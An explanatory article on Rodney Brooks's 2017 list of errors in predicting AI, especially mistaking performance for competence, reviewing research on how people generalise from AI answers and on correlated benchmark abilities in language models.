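# Rodney Brooks's errors in predicting AI: performance, competence, suitcase words and the record since 2017

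## Rodney Brooks and his 2017 list of errors

Rodney Brooks is an Australian roboticist and an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory for ten years. In September 2017 he published an essay arguing that seven ways of thinking lead people to make wrong predictions about AI and robots. He was disputing forecasts of great and sudden change, such as the loss of half of all jobs within two decades. On 1 January 2018 he added dated predictions, which he has scored in public ever since (Brooks, 2018). The 2017 essay did not discuss language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which had not yet reached the public.

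### Career and commitments

Brooks received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984, according to his MIT CSAIL biography page, *Rodney Brooks*. He directed the AI Laboratory and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, from 1997 to 2007.

Brooks made his name in a dispute over how to build robots. Robots at the time usually kept an internal description of their surroundings, written in symbols, and used it to plan their actions. The program had to revise the description whenever something moved, and the robots were very slow. Brooks proposed machines with roughly the intelligence of insects, in which sensing led almost directly to action. One was Genghis, a six-legged walking robot from around 1991. His maxim was "The world is its own best model", meaning that a robot needs a stored picture of the room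 less if it can look at the room again. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*, credits the idea with laying the foundations for today's AI-driven robots.

Brooks's insistence on bodies and contact with the world also shapes his view of software. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay of August 2017, he described robotics as the place where AI runs into the "un-sanitized natural world", and he thought that the natural world was winning. He argued that most AI products get a free pass on reliability because a person stands between them and the consequences and fills in whatever the system missed. A robot turning a door handle gets no such pass. His example was the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, to which his company iRobot gave six robots after the tsunami of March 2011. Steered by human operators, they opened doors, sent back pictures of dials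 and measured radiation. Their modest onboard AI could build a map, plan a path, right the robot after a fall and retrace the route if the signal dropped. The walking humanoids that companies showed to visiting presidents were no use there, and Brooks wrote that a team of people, usually six, ran those from off stage. His later writing suggests that he has distrusted demonstrations ever since.

He also has a financial and reputational stake in the subject. iRobot, which he co-founded in 1990, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Rethink Robotics, which ran from 2008 to October 2018, sold the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer. Brooks was its chairman and chief technology officer when he wrote the list. In 2019 he co-founded Robust AI. Its warehouse robot, Carter, is a cart that workers can push with one hand, as Winn (2026) describes in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*.

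These interests could bias Brooks in different directions. He sells robots, so he gains when customers expect robots to spread fast, yet he has spent years telling them the opposite. But Carter competes for buyers and investment with humanoid robots, which he criticizes most harshly. In *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, which Robust AI reprinted on its site, Heater calls him "Chief Humanoid Skeptic" and reports that the hundredth Carter is at work. This competition is a reason to discount his verdicts on humanoids a little, but it is less of a reason to discount his verdicts on software, where he has less to sell.

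### How the list came about

Two of the seven errors date from 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, replied that "think" and "intelligence" are suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's term for words that carry many different meanings. He argued that such words cover both performance, which is what a system does on a particular task, and competence, which is the wider range of related things a person who can do that task can also do. When people hear such a word applied to a system's performance, they assume the system has the competence too. His examples were chess programs and a program that labelled a photograph of a baby. He ended by comparing fears of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a warp drive.

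In 2015 Brooks treated this as one error, caused by ambiguous words. Two years later he split it in two and added five more. He published the full list, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), on his blog on 7 September, as part of a series on the future of robotics and AI. A shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, appeared in MIT Technology Review on 6 October. It omits the survey of predictions that opens the blog essay and names his targets in a single sentence. Brooks had written a column for the same magazine in November 2004, *The Other Exponentials*, about the mind-boggling rate at which many technologies besides computer chips were improving, so the fifth item on his list looks partly like a correction of himself.

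Three days after the magazine version appeared, Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) recommended it to sceptics and believers alike, but objected to one point. Brooks expected people to notice dangerous machines coming and to adjust along the way, and the reviewer answered that climate change had built up unnoticed until it was everywhere. H2O's course book *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Reading Group* assigned the article with the question of whether Brooks goes too far. Brooks still uses the list. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he attributed the hype about generative AI to confusing performance with competence and to belief in magic, and the hype about humanoids to exponentialism and to mistakes about the speed of deployment.

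### The predictions he was answering

On 2 September 2017, Brooks was provoked by a story on the financial news site MarketWatch that said robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story also said the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were doing that work at the time and how many realistic demonstrations there had been of robots doing it, and answered zero to both.

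He then sorted predictions about AI into four groups. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. He had entered the field to build such agents. He thought they were possible in principle but much further off than most pundits said, and he allowed that people might not be clever enough to build them.

The Singularity is the idea that an AI system will one day be better than people at AI research and will then improve itself, on ever faster computers, until nobody can foresee what follows. Some believers predicted it for 2029. Brooks countered with the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had known the full wiring of its 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the project to simulate the animal from the bottom up was, by its own account, not yet halfway there.

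His third group was misaligned values, the fear that very capable machines will pursue goals at odds with human ones. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which converts everything within reach into them. Brooks thought this incoherent because a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. People who hold the view usually reply that a machine could understand what people want and still not aim at it, but Brooks does not address this. The last group was the fear that machines will come to dislike people and set out to destroy them, which he attributed to films. He left out military robots as a separate subject.

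### The seven errors

The list runs as follows, in Brooks's order.

1. Overestimating and underestimating. People expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run, a pattern that the futurist Roy Amara turned into a one-sentence law.
2. Imagining magic. Nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough from anything that exists, so people talk as if it had none, and then no evidence can count against what they say.
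3. Performance versus competence. Someone sees a machine do one task and credits it with everything else that a person who can do the task could do.
4. Suitcase words. Researchers report that a machine "learns" or "reads" in some narrow sense, and the public supplies the full human one.
5. Exponentials. People assume that a quantity which has kept doubling will go on doubling. A physical limit or a satisfied market can stop it, and the growth may never have been exponential in the first place.
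6. Hollywood scenarios. Pundits drop one astonishing machine into a world that is otherwise like today's, and forget the lesser machines, and the years of getting used to them, that would have come before.
7. Speed of deployment. People used to software, where sending out a new version costs almost nothing, expect the same pace from equipment that someone has to buy, install and wire up, and that then lasts for decades.

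Brooks put letters beside each heading to show which of his four groups the error distorts most. The Singularity's letter appears beside every error except Hollywood scenarios, and it appears three times beside exponentials. Job forecasts have no letter, although one of them provoked the essay. The error most directly relevant to them is speed of deployment.

### AI in 2017 and the language model

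The AI successes people were talking about in 2017 were mostly at single tasks. Programs labelled photographs, turned speech into text and chose advertisements. AlphaGo, from the Google company DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before. All of these programs used machine learning, in which engineers design a program's structure and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside it, called parameters.

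In a companion essay, *Machine Learning Explained*, Brooks showed what that means with a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie built around 1960 out of 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position on the board and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move, and the operator drew a bead at random to choose the move. After a win he put back each drawn bead with three more of its colour, and after a loss he removed the drawn beads. The machine's play improved, but only its 1,087 bead counts ever changed. Nothing in it represented three in a row, and Michie had worked out beforehand, by hand and for this one game, which positions were equivalent. Brooks held that the systems of 2017, with their millions of parameters, also needed engineers to prepare the data and design the structure afresh for each new problem. A program for labelling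 photographs could not answer questions about them because it had no way to receive a question.

A language model is also a structure with billions of parameters. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). In training, the right answer is the word that actually came next in the text. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word, so the penalty is large for a confident wrong guess and almost zero for a confident right one. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across much of what people have written online. To produce text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model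 further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for completed tasks.

A speaker in *how to outwit generative ai* points out that there is a correct next word during training, but no correct reply when a user types "hello" to the finished model. It matters more for Brooks's list that, although predicting text is one task, the text includes recipes, legal arguments, computer programs and proofs, and a user can ask the same model about any of them without an engineer preparing anything. In 2017 Brooks could take it for granted that systems were narrow, because a system often had no way even to attempt a second task. With these models, people had to measure how narrow they were.

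### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

Brooks ends the essay by advising readers to check the argument for the seven pitfalls whenever a pundit warns of coming wonders or terrors. In his experience, two, three or four of them always turn up. A prediction whose argument fails this check has lost one reason for belief, but it may still be true, because someone else may have a better argument for it and bad arguments sometimes reach a true conclusion by luck. Assuming that a conclusion must be false because an argument for it is bad is a mistake that logicians call the argument from fallacy.

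The essay itself contains a good case of this. In 1965 Gordon Moore extrapolated from four data points to predict that the number of components on a microchip would double every year for ten years. A critic citing Brooks's fifth error could fairly have objected that four points were very little evidence. But anyone who concluded from that objection that chips were about to stop improving would have been badly wrong, because the growth lasted for fifty years, although the doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two.

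So when an argument fails, belief in its conclusion should depend on the remaining evidence, which may be strong or weak. Brooks often supplies some of that evidence. On driverless cars, he notes that a van drove itself for 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987 and that thirty years later nobody had deployed such vehicles at scale. That is evidence against an early date for wide deployment, whether or not the people predicting one have reasoned badly.

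But he does not always keep the two jobs separate. In the magazine he writes of fears of things "that are not going to happen", and he says the paper-clip machine could not exist in any version of the real world. A list of other people's mistakes cannot establish these claims about the future. They need facts, and facts about the state of AI go out of date. In 2017 Brooks argued against the Singularity by writing that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was fair at the time. When Robust AI deployed its hundredth Carter, he told Heater that the whole company had changed course within a few months because coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, had "gotten real".

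## Inferring broad ability from one success

People often judge someone's competence, meaning their wider range of related abilities, from their performance on a single task. (The linguist Noam Chomsky used the same two words for a different distinction.) Brooks (2017) gives two examples. When a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions in a visitor's own language, the visitor will probably also ask how to pay on the bus. Parents whose teenager has connected a games console to the household wifi will ask the teenager to set up the new tablet too. Brooks thinks people are generally good at these judgments.

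The trouble comes when the performer is a machine. The reasoning then runs:

1. The machine did task A.
2. People who can do A can usually do B and C as well.
3. So the machine can probably do B and C.

Both premises may be true and the conclusion still false, because the second premise is about people. The conclusion follows only if A and B also go together in the machine, and hardly anyone states that premise. For example, someone watching a humanoid robot dance might assume it can climb stairs, because every dancer they have seen before was a person who could.

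### Why the inference works for people

One success suggests broader ability in a person largely because the same experience often teaches several skills. A stranger who knows the way to the museum has spent time in the city, and so has probably taken a bus there.

Some human abilities also serve many tasks. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, psychologists' best-supported classification of cognitive abilities, has three layers, one of which consists of capacities that belong to no particular domain (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). Someone who reasons well, for example, has an advantage both in algebra and in reading a contract.

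People's mistakes follow patterns, which is why a short exam can test a whole subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a person who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. That person will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions for which, of all the interpretations of a concept that people hold, only the correct one gives the right answer every time. The definition guarantees nothing about interpretations that no person holds. If a machine can misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, it may pass the exam and still get other haikus wrong.

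Even with people, an inference from one ability to another may not work in reverse. Brooks points out that someone who can drive a manual car can surely drive an automatic, but that it is doubtful whether a North American who drives an automatic can drive a manual. He also concedes that prejudice against outsiders can override these estimates of ability, and he traces racism and sexism to that failure.

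### Why a machine can be different

A person who solves a problem in two steps has normally mastered the first step. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) tested whether the same holds for a neural network, using an artificial task whose answer depended on five sums taken from a board of records. Through training on the final task, the network learned only a patchy version of the sums. The researchers could read approximate values from its internal activity, and the errors in those values explained some of its wrong answers. Other wrong answers remained even when the network had the exact sums and used them.

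Current language models can also extend a pattern differently from most people. In one experiment collected in *CogGym* (2026), participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. Only 18% said it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. People had weighed that rule against the fact that the examples were all in the teens and thirties. The researchers picked this trial because the gap was so wide, so it is evidence that such differences exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

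### The chess program and the photograph of a baby

In 2015, Brooks gave examples of machines that did one thing very well but lacked nearly all the related abilities a person would have. Chess programs had been beating champions since 1997. They searched through a tree of possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions. Brooks wrote that such a program could give no reason for a move except that it led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. A human player can explain why a certain kind of move is good and teach that to someone else. A learner could practise against the program but had to work out the lessons alone. The program also had no notion that it was playing chess, or of what playing is.

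Those limits still apply to chess engines on their own. The strongest now evaluate positions with a neural network, but they still search a tree and return a move and a number. Language models, by contrast, can explain why a knight is usually better placed near the centre, adapt the explanation for a beginner and describe what chess is. Early chatbots could do this but also proposed illegal moves, which would be as strange in a person as playing at an engine's level without being able to explain the game. A developer can now connect a language model to an engine, so that the engine supplies the moves and the model supplies the commentary, but the commentary may not match how the engine chose the move.

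Brooks argued that making brute-force programs play better brought them no closer to competence in chess, and this has held up well. The ability to explain came from training on text, not from faster search.

His other example was a network that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gave that description could also see that the baby fills the middle of the picture. According to Brooks, the network could only give each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby. It could not rule out that pixels at opposite edges were parts of the same baby, and it could not relate the position of an eye to that of a foot. It might therefore have labelled a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby". A robot also could not have used the network to work out where to reach to pick the baby up, feed it or change its nappy.

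Most of the visual limits have gone. Networks that draw a box or an outline around each object in a photograph were already in use when Brooks published his list in 2017. Language models that accept images can now identify where the baby is and what it is holding, and describe what is odd about a picture, although they still make mistakes. The physical limits have changed less. Robots use similar networks to find and grasp objects, but parents do not use robots to change nappies.

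In 2015 Brooks knew that researchers were trying to add attention and consistent spatial structure to these networks. He wrote that nobody could tell how long this would take or whether the approach would hit a dead end. Within three years researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, a network design built around attention that most language models now use. Brooks described the network of 2015 fairly, but he also said that people were grossly overestimating what machines would do over the next few decades. He could not support that claim by showing that one network had narrow abilities, because the next machine might work differently.

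### The inference as a conditional probability

The second premise of the argument is a claim about a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. Leaving lucky successes aside, it is

P(can do B | did A) = P(can do both A and B) / P(can do A).

This is the share of those who can do A who can also do B, and it depends on which group you count. Suppose A is summarising a contract and B is noticing that the contract lacks an essential clause. The numbers in this table are invented.

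| Invented numbers | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | 1,000 | 100 |
| Can do A | 200 | 80 |
| Can do B | 250 | 40 |
| Can do both | 180 | 32 |
| P(can do B) | 250/1,000 = 25% | 40/100 = 40% |
| P(can do B given A) | 180/200 = 90% | 32/80 = 40% |

Among these people, a good summary raises the probability of B from 25% to 90%, so it is strong evidence of B. Among the AI systems, it is no evidence of B, because the probability is 40% with or without it. A law firm that applies the human rate to an AI system that has written a good summary will overestimate the probability of B by 50 percentage points.

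Suppose also that the firm gains £100 when the system can spot the missing clause and loses £400 when it cannot. If the firm assumes the human rate of 90%, it expects to gain 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £400 = £50. At the system's true rate of 40%, the expected result is 0.4 × £100 − 0.6 × £400, a loss of £200. The firm should use the system only if the probability of success is above 80%.

The human rate can also be too low. A person who writes good Finnish is hardly more likely than anyone else to write good Swahili, but a language model trained on text in both languages may well be good at both.

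Mancoridis and colleagues measured a conditional probability of this kind, the chance that a language model that has correctly defined a concept will fail to use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When they had to say whether a given example was genuine, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 27% wrong answers.

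The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers have long since replaced, so these rates don't describe current models. The evidence about people is also weaker than the evidence about models. The researchers assumed that a person who could define a concept could use it, and supported this with examples of failures that they judged no such person would make.

### How people generalise from an AI's answers

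Brooks offered no experiment to show that people make this error with machines. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call this the human generalization function and write it *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is a person's estimate of the chance that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing how it answered *x*′.

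Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects and law to puzzles that benchmark designers had chosen because they were hard for language models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should barely affect anyone's confidence in a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. People thus seem more careful than Brooks suggests. After a success, they become more confident about subjects that seem related, much as they would with a person.

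The pattern was regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

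These habits can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do arithmetic and nothing else, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will also trust it with single-variable calculus, while giving the first model only arithmetic. The second model then makes more mistakes because the user asks it questions it can't answer. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an account of the study for general readers, gives the everyday example of a clinician deciding which cases are worth taking to the model.

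The researchers tested whether this happens with eight real models, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4. They scored how well people's expectations, estimated using BERT, matched each model's right and wrong answers. They varied the weight on wrong answers to represent users who would rely on a model only if their confidence in it exceeded a certain threshold. GPT-4 scored best at thresholds of 50% (0.569) and 90% (0.408). At 99%, where wrong answers counted most, it scored worst (0.379), below the much weaker Alpaca (0.392). The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where the stakes are high.

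That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the gap at the 99% threshold is 0.013, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the human beliefs used to calculate it are BERT's estimates. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. It is an average over those errors, so it ignores how many errors a model makes, which also matters to users. By BERT's estimates, people gave each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. They foresaw GPT-4's errors slightly less well, but GPT-4 could still have done less harm in total if it made far fewer. The result also covers only models from 2023 or earlier, so it cannot settle whether people misjudge the strongest models of late 2026 more than weaker ones.

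In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people assume a machine has a single level of ability within a subject, and that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. When people see a machine solve a hard problem, they therefore infer that it has high ability and expect it to solve easier ones. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty a person perceives for an AI as λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI). A λ of 1 means the person judges the machine entirely as if it were human.

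The test used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and its success on a problem was not correlated with how many people had failed it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people had failed, though they expected a smaller effect than for humans. For each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, they lowered their forecast by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for a human.

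In a further experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for easy and hard problems. The human was better on the easy ones (78% against 66%) and the AI on the hard ones (66% against 23%). After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. This is good evidence that a humanlike presentation strengthens the error, although each group had fewer than 60 people.

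The same habit can turn people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers were at least close to the topic, while others missed it in a way no person would. After seeing answers that missed the topic, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after seeing answers close to it, although other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless.

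In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people the same simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted it to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively, and varied the order of the tasks. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with 3 to 4 points more. This shows that people carry confidence from one task to another even when the tasks have little in common. The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because someone who does not know whether an assistant's abilities go together has some reason to carry a little confidence across.

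In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected an AI tool's errors on simple diagrams to reduce people's reliance on it more than errors on complex ones. Their 577 participants watched the tool make ten diagrams and then bid real money to use it. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the difference between errors on easy and hard diagrams was about one cent, which could easily be due to chance. This result fits poorly with Dreyfuss and Raux's account, under which errors on easy diagrams should have lowered bids clearly more. One possible reason is that participants saw ten results in an orderly sequence, so they could learn the tool's own pattern and had less need to rely on what they knew about people.

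Neither experiment can show whether people misjudge a model more when it is more capable, because the researchers set the error rates themselves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one way this could happen, which is that people may overestimate how much making a model larger improves its work on a task. It also allows that they may underestimate the improvement. Using a model may not correct either belief quickly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people to predict how well they would do at making an image with a chatbot, and afterwards to rate how well they had done. It concluded that users' ratings reflect expectations more than performance.

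### When the inference is legitimate

It is reasonable to infer ability at one task from success at another when someone has measured how often the two go together in machines of that kind. In the simplest case, the two tasks are the same. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another sample from the same source. Similarly, we can predict without a theory of a chess engine's mind that if it beats a champion on Monday, it will play just as well on Tuesday.

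Inferring success at a different task, B, from success at task A takes more evidence. Someone has to test many systems, or many versions of one system, on both tasks. Those that succeed at A must succeed at B more often than the whole group does. Otherwise success at A is no evidence of success at B, as with the invented contract systems. The tests also have to resemble the work the user has in mind, because a high average does not show that a system is reliable at that work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes systems that are good on average but unreliable in places users cannot see in advance. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

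People can rely on a machine that does not resemble a person if they know what its successes imply. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation. People trust it because they know that if it multiplies one pair of numbers correctly, it will multiply the next pair correctly too, and that this skill does not extend to other tasks. That knowledge remains valid for decades because a calculator does not change. A language model's maker, however, may retrain it within months, and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* found that further training can make a network lose an intermediate skill it had already acquired, so a correlation measured on one version may not hold for the next.

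## How well one success predicts another in language models

By 2017, image-labelling programs could correctly caption a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. In his essay that year, Brooks listed six questions that anyone who had given that caption could answer: what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether a person can eat one, roughly how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather is suitable. The programs could not answer any of them. They could only label more pictures, and they had no knowledge that parks are usually outdoors or that people have ages. Brooks still thought they were useful to search engine companies, because a search engine shows several pictures and the user can skip the wrong ones.

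A current language model that accepts images can write the caption and answer all six questions. The first five answers are that a Frisbee is a round disc, a casual player can throw it a few tens of metres, nobody can eat it, two people are enough for a game, and a three-month-old cannot play. For the question about the weather, the model can describe the sunshine in the photograph, but it needs a forecast to answer for today, which many chatbots can look up.

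Someone who sees a correct caption from such a model can therefore expect sensible answers to simple follow-up questions, which is the inference Brooks warned against. But the test is easy, because five of the six questions don't depend on the photograph, and people have written so much about Frisbees that a model trained only on text could answer those five. Brooks's essay has also been online since 2017, so the questions may be in the training data. Success on them is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks.

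### Brooks's charge against generative AI

In May 2025 Brooks applied the same diagnosis to language models. He had by then made the error his "first law" of AI: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks thinks fluent language leads people to overestimate models in this way. A person who writes easily on any subject can usually reason and tell true statements from false ones, so people credit a fluent model with the same abilities. They then expect it to do any white-collar job, since those jobs require a person to be good with language. He compares the model to a fast-talking con man. Academics, investors and founders were betting that a system able to reason had emerged inside the trained network. Brooks thought they were wrong and that a language model could only predict which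 words were likely to come next.

This combines a claim about people with a claim about models. The experiments on how people generalise from an AI's answers give the claim about people some support, but not enough to justify the word "wildly". The claim about models does not follow from how they work. Models are trained to predict the next word, and that task does not limit what a network may compute to do it well. For example, to predict reliably what comes after "17 × 24 =", for sums that do not appear in its training data, a network has to do the multiplication in some form. Language models have since proved theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove, so they can reason in at least the sense that mathematics requires. Researchers have to measure separately whether fluency, or any other success, predicts success at white-collar work.

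### Evidence that abilities go together

Researchers measure how well one success predicts another by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single number for each model will account for most of the differences in scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on mental tests follow this pattern. Psychologists call the number the general factor.

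Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found the same pattern in 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. One factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had found three factors in 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. These three factors were correlated, so the two studies disagree less than their different numbers of factors suggest.

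Studies of newer models also find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *Messier* (2026) covered agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser.

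| Study | Models | Measures compared | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90.0% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 54.8% |

The studies used slightly different statistical methods, so small differences between rows mean little. For comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40–60% as the usual figure for people.

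A share of variance does not directly tell a user how well one score predicts another, but it is possible to get a rough figure from it. If *k* measures all correlate with one another equally, at *r*, the main dimension accounts for

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance, and any one measure predicts *r*² of the variance in any other. With five measures, a share of 90% implies that *r* is about 0.88, so one benchmark predicts about 77% of the variance in another. The 54.8% for agents implies that *r* is about 0.44, so one group of agent tasks predicts only about 19% of the variance in another. The groups were programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, operating graphical interfaces and calling functions. On this estimate, learning that an agent programs better than its rivals says rather little about whether it also operates graphical interfaces better.

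Real correlations between tests vary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a programming benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge, although that figure may be based on as few as five models.

Zhu tested prediction directly, using the four of the 12 benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks done with tools, such as work in a command-line terminal. Zhu left out each of the four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance. Describing each model with three numbers did slightly better, at 81%, but the plain average did better when the prediction method was based on decision trees. This is good evidence that work-like benchmarks largely measure the same thing as academic ones. But an average over 11 benchmarks, each with many questions, contains far more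 information than one correct answer or one impressive demonstration.

### What could inflate the general factor

Benchmarks agree partly because the models being compared differ in many ways at once, including size and release date. Similarly, if a psychologist gave mental tests to people aged 4 to 40, nearly all the scores would rise together, and the general factor would be much larger than in a group of adults. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, subtracted from each score the score predicted from the model's size. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

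Developers rarely publish the sizes of the newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. After this adjustment, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. This drop is very uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Zhu's data include the same model several times under different settings, and counting each model once made the drop larger, at 24 points.

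Whether to make this adjustment depends on the decision. A firm deciding whether to replace a model from 2024 should use the full general factor, because later models are better. If it is choosing between two models released in the same month, it should expect benchmarks to agree less than they do in the unadjusted correlations.

The benchmarks may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The two correlations are close, which could mean that models have a broad general ability or that the categories differ less than their names suggest.

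Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much of the same online text, which probably makes the models good and bad at similar tasks. They would then differ mainly in how much training they had. A general factor found among such models might not appear among systems built differently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main dimension captured about half the variance in scores across benchmarks created since 2023. The post offers two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together.

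Models scored high on the second dimension in the data if they were good at multi-step tasks with tools and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents. This suggests that Anthropic's work on one ability did not automatically carry over to others. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the second dimension was barely distinguishable from noise. The question matters for extrapolation because, if the correlation between abilities is contingent on developers' choices, one success predicts another only among the tasks they have worked on, and the prediction may fail on an unusual task that nobody trained for.

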